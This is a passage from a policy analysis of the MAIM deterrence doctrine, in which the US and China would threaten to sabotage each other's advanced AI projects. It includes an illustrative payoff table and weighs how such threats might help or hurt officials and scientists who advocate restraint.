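Hardliners in both countries can say that if their country slows down, the other will win. MAIM is designed to remove that fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading in AI is worth 100 to a government and trailing is worth -100. If either country races, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody loses control of an AI, which is worth -500 to both countries. If both race and nobody loses control, each is equally likely to lead. If both hold back, neither gains or loses.

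Now suppose that each government has an 80 percent chance of disabling a project that races before the project does any good or harm, and that the owner of a disabled project loses 20. The table shows the average result for one government.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no sabotage | 0 | −140 |
| Race, no sabotage | +40 | −50 |
| Hold back, with sabotage | 0 | −28 |
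| Race, with sabotage | −8 | −34 |

Racing gives a country the better result whatever its rival does, unless each can sabotage the other's AI projects, in which case holding back does. An official who recommends restraint then only has to convince colleagues that each side can stop the other, not that the rival is trustworthy.

Several earlier findings support this case. Chinese survey respondents cared more about whether a war would succeed than about the losses it would bring, and MAIM mainly threatens to make a project fail. Chinese pressure on Taiwan seemed better at discouraging new steps than at reversing old ones, and neither country has yet taken the step of a full recursion. The demand is also narrow, since a project that stayed below the line would in principle be safe. Both countries would face the same threat, which may make compliance less humiliating than it was for Iran.

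### The case that it would silence them

The margins in the table are small. If a leader also loses 10 points at home for appearing to give in to a foreign threat, racing becomes the better choice again, whatever the rival does. The example also assumes that a government that holds back is safe from attack, but Iran was attacked twice during negotiations.

A threat of sabotage also makes it harder for advocates of restraint to defend the inspections and unfortified data centres that MAIM calls for. Information from inspections that reassures a foreign government about a data centre could also help it attack the site. Iranian officials made this complaint about the IAEA, and Chinese officials could have stronger grounds for it if the state that wanted inspections had openly promised sabotage. A Chinese official who recommended leaving data centres unfortified the week after an American threat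 would be putting his career at serious risk.

The 1972 limits on missile defence suggest that leaders can sometimes accept vulnerability. But Washington and Moscow could each still destroy the other after being attacked. A country that lost its main AI project might have no comparable way to retaliate except by threatening something other than AI.

Scientists would be especially exposed to suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders among the possible means of sabotage, so investigators would have reason to question anyone with foreign contacts. Chinese authorities had reportedly advised leading AI researchers against visiting the United States even before any such threat. Yao is probably too eminent to silence easily, but a younger researcher might well skip the next meeting with Americans.

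This suggests that a threat could persuade Xi to hold back and still weaken the people who had recommended restraint. He could stop a risky project, give the security services control of the laboratories and end the scientific exchanges. Washington would get a delay but have fewer people in China to talk to about extending it.

### If the threat came from Beijing

If China announced that it would disable any American project in which AI systems improved themselves without human control, it would be demanding something close to Amodei's proposed speed limit. Sacks could then say that American companies wanted Congress to pass a law that Beijing was trying to impose by force, and that argument would be hard to answer in a short television interview.

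Amodei supports export controls, so few people could plausibly call him Beijing's agent. Lifland would be more vulnerable to that accusation, because he wants a pause partly as a signal to China. The employees' letter falls between the two, because it asks for international coordination but not an immediate halt. Warnings about China already make Americans in both parties warier of scientific exchange, so cooperation with Chinese researchers would probably lose support sooner than domestic safety tests would.

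A sabotage threat could hinder even some domestic measures. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, but after a threat the security agencies would want to vet them or keep them out. Chinese-born researchers would probably face suspicion too. Hendrycks and colleagues note that any American crash programme would have to draw a large share of its staff from Chinese nationals.

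People who are hostile to China can still support regulating AI. A Chinese threat would give Washington a security reason to supervise the laboratories closely, which Sacks has resisted. The government might then acquire the inspectors and legal powers needed to slow the companies down, even if it first used them to speed the companies up. A Chinese threat could therefore help Americans who want only domestic oversight, while hurting those who want a deal with Beijing.

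The size of the public reaction is also uncertain. In the East China Sea experiment, a near miss had much less effect on Americans than a deadly attack. The public might forget a Chinese statement about data centres within a week, at least until China acted on it.

### Open doctrine, private warnings and mutual limits

An open doctrine lets laboratories as well as leaders know what to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja also value some ambiguity, and point out that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response. Ambiguity may deter a cautious government, but it makes restraint harder to argue for. A Chinese official cannot promise colleagues that staying within a limit will keep them safe if Washington has not said where the limit is.

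After a private warning, Xi could stop a project and call it a safety decision, which would fit what he already says about human control. The new AI dialogue could carry such a warning, though using it for threats might make it useless for anything else. Private warnings also reach few people, so a company could cross the line that triggers sabotage without knowing it existed.

If both countries accepted the same limit, officials in each could defend it as their own government's policy and point to what the rival had given up. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Either country could still resort to sabotage, but it would be responding to a broken agreement rather than enforcing its own view of what its rival may build.

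Hendrycks and colleagues object that governments will break such agreements unless the agreements are backed by force, and that nobody can yet verify a voluntary halt. Their second objection is harder to answer. On the first, they also argue that sabotage is already easy and that rivals should expect it. If Chinese intelligence analysts agree, they would learn little from a public announcement, and hardliners would have a speech to quote. The main benefit of an announcement would be to make the line clearer, and negotiators could do that too if Trump overcame his reluctance to accept new guardrails.
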